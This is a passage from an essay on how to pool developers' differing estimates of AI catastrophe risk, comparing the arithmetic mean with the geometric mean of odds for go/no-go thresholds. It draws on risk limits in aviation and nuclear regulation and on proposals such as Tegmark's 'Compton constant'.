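Even Sevilla preferred the arithmetic mean here, because the distributions rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. The uncertainty comes mostly from the possibility of a fat tail, in which extreme events are far more likely than ordinary experience suggests. Ruling that out should be the priority. He would still have reported both numbers, to show how easily new information could change the answer.

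Grilo recognised this point but kept the median. That choice has some merit, because equal weights let a poorly fitting distribution determine the result. However, the data can help to set the weights. Suppose the distribution giving one in a thousand fits the data ten times worse than each of the others, and all five seemed equally plausible beforehand. Its weight then falls from 20% to 2.4%, and the weighted mean falls to about one in 37,000, which is still some 270 times the median. An organiser would have to be almost certain that the fat-tailed distribution was wrong for the weighted mean to fall to one in 10 million, and historical data seldom include enough extreme events to justify that certainty.

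Grilo said it would be good to investigate similar cases and see which method did better. Sevilla suggested building toy models of how people predict extreme events, but wasn't sure which model would be right.

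## What does each rule do to a go or no-go threshold?

Nobody knows which rule handles small probabilities better, but the choice between them changes a decision only when the go or no-go threshold lies between the two pooled probabilities. For estimates of 0.1% and 10%, the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% and the arithmetic mean gives 5.05%. If the threshold is below 1.04%, the decision is no-go under both rules, and if it is above 5.05%, the decision is go under both.

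One way to set a threshold is to compare what the step would gain with what a catastrophe would cost. Let B be the benefit of taking the step, L the loss if a catastrophe follows, and p the probability of the catastrophe. Taking the step has an expected value of B − pL, and leaving it alone has a value of zero, so the step is worth taking when

p < B / L

A benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 500, as in the training run used earlier to illustrate Ord's argument, give a threshold of 2%. (If a catastrophe would also wipe out the benefit, the threshold is B/(B + L), or 1.96%.)

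The same formula gives the expected loss from a wrong decision. If the true risk is 1.04% and the threshold is 2%, stopping gives up an expected net gain of 0.96% of the loss at stake. If the true risk is 5.05%, proceeding leads to an expected net loss of 3.05% of that amount.

| Threshold | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Cost of stopping if the risk is 1.04% | Cost of proceeding if the risk is 5.05% |
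|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Stop | Stop | None | 4.55% |
| 2% | Stop | Proceed | 0.96% | 3.05% |
| 3% | Stop | Proceed | 1.96% | 2.05% |
| 4% | Stop | Proceed | 2.96% | 1.05% |
| 6% | Proceed | Proceed | 4.96% | None |

At a threshold of 2%, wrongly proceeding is about three times as bad as wrongly stopping. An organiser who thought the risk must be one of these two figures should stop if 5.05% had more than a 24% chance of being right. At a threshold of 4%, they should stop only if that chance was above 74%. The case for stopping is strongest for thresholds near the bottom of the range, where the step offers little benefit for its risk.

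The rules lead to different decisions over a narrower range of thresholds when the estimates are closer together. For the 2022 tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3%, that range is 1.07% to 1.69%. For the five developers' estimates, it is 1.00% to 2.88%.

### The same decision with higher thresholds

Tammet and colleagues simulated decisions of this kind. A system receives two reports of the chance that an answer is faulty, then either sends the answer for human review or releases it. Releasing a faulty answer costs more than a review, and the ratio of the two costs is the threshold. A review corresponds to stopping the step because both give up something certain to avoid a possible loss.

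The study compared each rule's spending with that of someone who knew in advance which answers were faulty, and counted the difference as avoidable expense. In one case, the reports rested on independent evidence, a faulty release caused a loss of 1, and a review cost 0.2. Even using the exact probabilities then led to an avoidable expense of 0.165 per decision. In the study's example of using an average instead, the expense was 0.182, about 10% more. When the reports formed a mixture, the arithmetic mean achieved the minimum avoidable expense.

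At a threshold of 50%, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds and the product of the odds all cost the same, because with two reports they always lead to the same decision. The arithmetic mean exceeds 50% when p₁ + p₂ > 1. The other two exceed 50% when the product of the odds is above 1, which means p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and multiplying out the right-hand side turns this into p₁ + p₂ > 1 again. (With three reports the two averages can split. For 1%, 60% and 95%, the arithmetic mean is 52% and the geometric mean of odds is 40%.)

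Their thresholds ran from 20% to 80%, so the 10% penalty doesn't apply to a catastrophe threshold of 2% or less. Their link between thresholds and forecasting scores is more useful here. A Brier score adds up the losses the forecast would cause at every threshold, all weighted equally. The log score adds up the same losses but weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows very large near 0% and 100%. Thresholds between 1.04% and 5.05% therefore count about ten times as much in the log score as an equally wide band around 50%. An organiser with a low threshold who wants to learn from past forecasts should look at log scores first.

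### What the formula assumes

The formula requires the benefit and the loss to be in the same unit, which can be uncomfortable. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a threshold of 2% means that the step's benefit is worth 160 million lives, and a threshold of one in a million means that it is worth 8,000. Few single training runs could plausibly be worth 160 million lives. Counting the people who would never be born lowers the threshold further. Treating extinction as infinitely bad lowers it to zero, so no estimate above zero is acceptable and the pooling rule hardly matters.

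*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) shows how much the acceptable risk depends on the benefit. In its example, a taxi driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. If each passenger had forty years to live and valued a minute saved as much as a minute of life, the threshold for accepting would be a risk of about one in four million. The driver's 1% is about 42,000 times that threshold, but the same risk might be acceptable for an operation that saves a patient's life.

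The formula also sets the risk of stopping at zero. If one developer stops and a less careful rival takes a similar step, a 1% risk may remain. A threshold of 2% for the risk added by going ahead then becomes a threshold of 3% for the total risk. This argument is easy to abuse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that if companies count the risk from competitors' expected systems in this way, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

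The option to wait usually lowers the threshold. Suppose a year's delay would cost a tenth of the benefit and give the developers time to remove the risk. Going ahead now then gains only that tenth, so the threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%. If the year would only halve the risk, the threshold is 0.4%. In both cases, the developers with estimates of 0.1% and 10% should wait under either rule. The rules give different answers at 2% only if the choice is between now and never, or if the developers would learn very little by waiting.

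Finally, B and L have to cover everyone affected. A developer that counts only its own revenue as the benefit and its own bankruptcy as the loss will get a very different ratio from the public, which bears most of the harm. Koessler and colleagues argue for this reason that regulators have a better claim than companies to set the limit. They also suggest a larger safety margin for harms that are severe and irreversible. Halving the threshold from 2% to 1% would give a no-go under both rules for the original pair of estimates, though the geometric mean of odds, at 1.04%, would be only just above the limit.

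### Who can stop a step

Under the arithmetic mean, a single developer can force a stop. With n developers, the pooled estimate exceeds the threshold whenever their estimates add up to more than n times the threshold, so one estimate above that level is enough, whatever the others report. With five developers and a threshold of 2%, one estimate above 10% forces a stop.

No developer can ensure on its own that the step goes ahead. An estimate of zero removes only that developer's contribution, so the step still can't go ahead if the other four estimates add up to more than 10%.

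Under the geometric mean of odds, estimates above and below the threshold can cancel out. An estimate with five times the threshold's odds balances one with a fifth of them. With a 2% threshold, an estimate of 10% is balanced by one of 0.37%, so an estimate of 0.1% more than offsets it. The next table gives the fifth developer's estimate that would put the pool exactly at 2%. The step is stopped if that developer's actual estimate is higher and goes ahead if it is lower.

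| The other four all estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.6% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 6% | 25.4% |
| 3% | No estimate is low enough | 0.39% |
| 10% | No estimate is low enough | 0.0023% |

In the top row, a developer who has found a serious flaw that the others missed can stop the step under the arithmetic mean by reporting about 10%, but would have to be practically certain of disaster to stop it under the geometric mean of odds. In the bottom row, four developers who each see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe can't stop the step under the geometric mean of odds if the fifth reports one in 50,000. Even if everyone is honest, that result is hard to defend unless the fifth developer has extraordinary evidence.

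The arithmetic mean's near-veto guards against the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer decides, but it can let the most pessimistic one decide instead. Suppose the threshold is 2%, the true risk is 1%, and each of five developers independently has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly giving an estimate above 10%. There is then a 41% chance that at least one of them does so and blocks a worthwhile step. Each such mistake forgoes an expected net benefit equal to 1% of the loss at stake, whereas proceeding at a true risk of 5% brings an expected net loss of 3% of it.

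The veto level also depends on the size of the panel. At a 2% threshold, adding a sixth developer raises it from 10% to 12% for the same step, and with fifty or more developers nobody can stop a step alone. Whoever chooses the panel can influence the decision under either rule. The estimates of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% fail a 2% threshold under the arithmetic mean, but pass if three more developers at 0.1% join. Under the geometric mean of odds, the same estimates pass, but fail if three more developers at 10% join. An organiser who wants a veto that doesn't depend on panel size could make it a separate rule, for example by stopping any step that one developer rates above 10%.

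### A threshold belongs to its rule

If an organiser switches rules but keeps the same threshold, the panel accepts a different level of risk. Suppose the two developers' estimates always differ by a factor of 100. The arithmetic mean reaches 2% when the estimates are about 0.04% and 4%. The geometric mean of odds for those estimates is about 0.4%, so a 0.4% threshold on the geometric mean is about as strict as a 2% threshold on the arithmetic mean.

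That conversion works only for a hundredfold disagreement. The table shows the geometric mean of odds for two estimates whose arithmetic mean is 2%.

| Ratio between the two estimates | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.89% |
| 10 | 1.16% |
| 100 | 0.40% |
| 1,000 | 0.13% |

A fixed threshold of 0.4% on the geometric mean would be much too strict for developers who nearly agree and too loose for developers whose estimates differ a thousandfold. The organiser could adjust the threshold to the spread of the estimates each time, but that would only reproduce the arithmetic mean. The formula B/L applies to the probability of catastrophe, so an organiser who uses it with the geometric mean of odds has to believe that the geometric mean is that probability. A lower threshold chosen to offset the rule's low numbers would no longer follow from B/L.

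### Limits in other industries

Other dangerous industries use numerical limits, and most are far below any estimate in the examples above. Koessler and colleagues collected several.

| Risk | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aviation: a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power: death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
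| US rocket launches: debris, toxic release and blast combined | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accidents that kill 1,000 people | From 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the regulator |

These limits cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly with the estimate for one training run. But a developer's 0.1%, spread evenly over ten years, comes to 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the UK's upper limit for the death of one member of the public. A catastrophe would kill far more people, and some regulators tighten their limits much faster than the number of deaths grows. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is 1 in 100,000 a year divided by N², or one in a billion a year for a thousand deaths. The formula wasn't designed for extinction, but for eight billion deaths it gives about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, which is effectively zero.

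If the limit is below every developer's estimate, both rules stop the step, because each returns a number between the lowest and highest estimates. For example, a limit of one in a million stops a step that developers rate at 0.1% and 10%. The choice of rule matters again once a developer reports an estimate below the limit. If one developer reports 0.1% and another reports one in ten billion, the geometric mean of odds is about one in three million and the step goes ahead, while the arithmetic mean is 0.05%, which is 500 times the limit. A developer that wants to proceed therefore has a reason to report a very low estimate when the geometric mean is used.

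Few regulators seem to have derived their limits from costs and benefits. According to Koessler and colleagues, most copied other industries or countries, and some looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. Shipping regulators, an exception, calculated how much benefit aviation delivers for each death it causes, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied that ratio to ships. This method would suit AI badly because revenue leaves out much of what people hope to gain from AI, such as scientific discoveries.

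The US used to set a separate launch limit of 30 in a million for each of the three dangers, then replaced these with one combined limit roughly equal to their sum. An organiser who sets separate limits for misuse and loss of control likewise has to make sure that they add up to the intended total. With one combined limit, each developer should add up its probabilities for the routes before the organiser pools them, because pooling each route separately with the geometric mean of odds can give a lower total.

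Many industries use two limits instead of one. Above the upper limit the risk is unacceptable, and between the two the operator must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This is the "as low as reasonably practicable" standard in British safety law. The choice of pooling rule matters less often under such a scheme. With limits of 1% and 6%, both rules put the original pair in the middle band, and the developers would have to add safeguards before going ahead. The rules can still put a step in different bands, but a mistake then often means too much or too little safety work instead of a wrong decision to proceed.

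There is a similar dispute in nuclear regulation over how to summarise experts' views of earthquake hazard. AEG, a geologists' association, objected to US studies that treated all experts as equally accurate and took the average or median of their views. Current guidelines use the mean, according to *Impact Site Response Epistemic Uncertainty Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis Framework*, a paper from the engineering company Bechtel.

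### Limits for AI developers

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three students made the best-known call for AI companies to calculate a probability of catastrophe. They proposed calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb. According to a news report archived by News Sniffer, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the first test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million.

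Tegmark's own calculation for highly advanced AI came out at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He also wants several companies to agree on a standard method for the calculation, hoping this would create political pressure to comply.

Even with a shared method, the companies would need a pooling rule if they got different answers. Suppose one company's answer for loss of control is one in three million, like Compton's for the bomb, and another's is 90%, like Tegmark's. The arithmetic mean is 45% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.17%. With a 2% threshold, the step would be a clear no-go under the first rule and a clear go under the second. A sensible organiser would find out why the companies' answers differed by a factor of millions before acting on either mean.

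Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about calculating probabilities. They think that a limit on risk is better in principle than any substitute, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to settle a decision on their own. They recommend that companies state how much risk they would accept, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and then base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. If tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company would add safeguards without having to estimate the chance of an attack at that point.

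The pooling rule still matters under this arrangement, but earlier, when somebody decides where to set the capability limit. Suppose two developers agree that the risk grows with capability, give risk estimates that always differ by a factor of 100, and accept a pooled risk of up to 2%. Under the arithmetic mean, the limit belongs at the capability level where they estimate the risk at about 0.04% and 4%. Under the geometric mean of odds, it belongs where they estimate about 0.18% and 18%. The second limit permits systems that each developer considers more than four times as dangerous. Someone who later sees only the test results can't tell that a pooling rule helped set the limit.

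By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework naming capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, but none of the three appeared to have a clear limit on the probability and severity of harm. The closest thing to such a limit was Google's older commitment to proceed with risky applications only where "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", which is B > pL without numbers. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could base those thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors.

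The companies have revised their 2024 frameworks, so one of them may now include a probability. Anthropic, at least, still rates its risks in words, and an organiser has to decide what probability "very low" means before comparing it with a threshold of 2%.

Even when the estimates are poor, a numerical limit has an advantage over a verbal one, because a company that fixes it before seeing the estimate can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues point out that this also gives the company a reason to make the estimate low. They suggest using outside assessors, and splitting a risk into stages with different people estimating each one, so that nobody controls the total.

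They also suggest that crossing a limit needn't immediately trigger a stop. It could instead require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. That would be a reasonable response whenever the two pooling rules give results on opposite sides of the threshold, because it would provide information about the disagreement that makes those results differ.

### When steps repeat

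A threshold that looks strict for one step can allow a lot of risk over a series. Ten steps with a risk of just under 2% each have a combined risk of about 18%. To keep the total below 2%, the risk of each step would have to stay below about 0.2%.

The choice of rule makes this harder. In the earlier ten-step mixture, taking the arithmetic mean of the one-step risks and applying it to all ten steps gave 40% instead of the correct 33%. The organiser can get the correct figure by asking each developer for its ten-step risk and averaging those. The geometric mean of odds gives slightly different answers too, 10% if the organiser pools the one-step risks and 12% if the organiser pools the ten-step risks. Under either rule, the estimates should cover the same stretch of work as the decision. A company deciding on a programme of ten training runs shouldn't ask about the first one alone.

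Each safe step is evidence for the more optimistic developer. If the organiser gives that developer more weight accordingly, the estimated risk of the next step in this example falls to 2.7% after ten safe steps and below 2% after fourteen. But the organiser can't rely on getting that far, because the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the fourteen steps is 39%. If the organiser keeps equal weights and both developers keep repeating their original numbers, neither average changes.

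The reassurance also depends on the steps being alike. Each new AI model is usually more capable than the last, and a catastrophe may need a capability that no earlier model had. In that case ten safe steps are weak evidence about the eleventh, and the risk should fall by much less than the calculation suggests, or could even rise.

Ord used a risk that recurs every year to show that the right average depends on the question. In his example, two experts estimate the chance that an institution will fail in any given year at 10% and 0.1%, and the value of a decision depends on how long the institution lasts. The arithmetic mean, 5.05%, implies an average lifespan of about 20 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies about 96. Ord preferred the second answer, but thought it better still to average the lifespans. The experts' estimates imply lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years, which average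 505. A constant annual risk of 0.198% would give the same lifespan. This is the harmonic mean of the two estimates, and it is much lower than either pooled probability.

Sevilla objected that averaging the lifespans first throws away information. Another reader explained that the figures look so far apart because applying one annual risk forever ignores the evidence from survival. Each year the institution survives makes the lower estimate more likely. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, there is a 33% chance of failure within ten years and a 50% chance within about 33 years. The average lifespan is 505 years only because the institution probably lasts for centuries if the optimist is right.

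The same numbers apply to a series of AI steps. A developer could truthfully claim that the expected number of steps before a catastrophe is 505, even though there is a one-in-three chance of a catastrophe in the first ten. This average is a poor measure for deciding whether to take the next step, because a very long future in the good case can't make up for a high chance of having no future. It may still be the right measure for someone planning an endowment.

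Ord made the same point with a holiday rental. Two surveyors put the chance that the building collapses on any given night at 50% and 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of odds is about one in three million, which looks safe, but nobody should sleep there tonight. The expected number of nights before a collapse is still enormous. One reader replied that both surveyors must be badly wrong, since hardly any rental is that likely to fall down and no building is that solid. The reader thought a sensible guest would go by how often rentals collapse. That works for buildings because there are millions of them.
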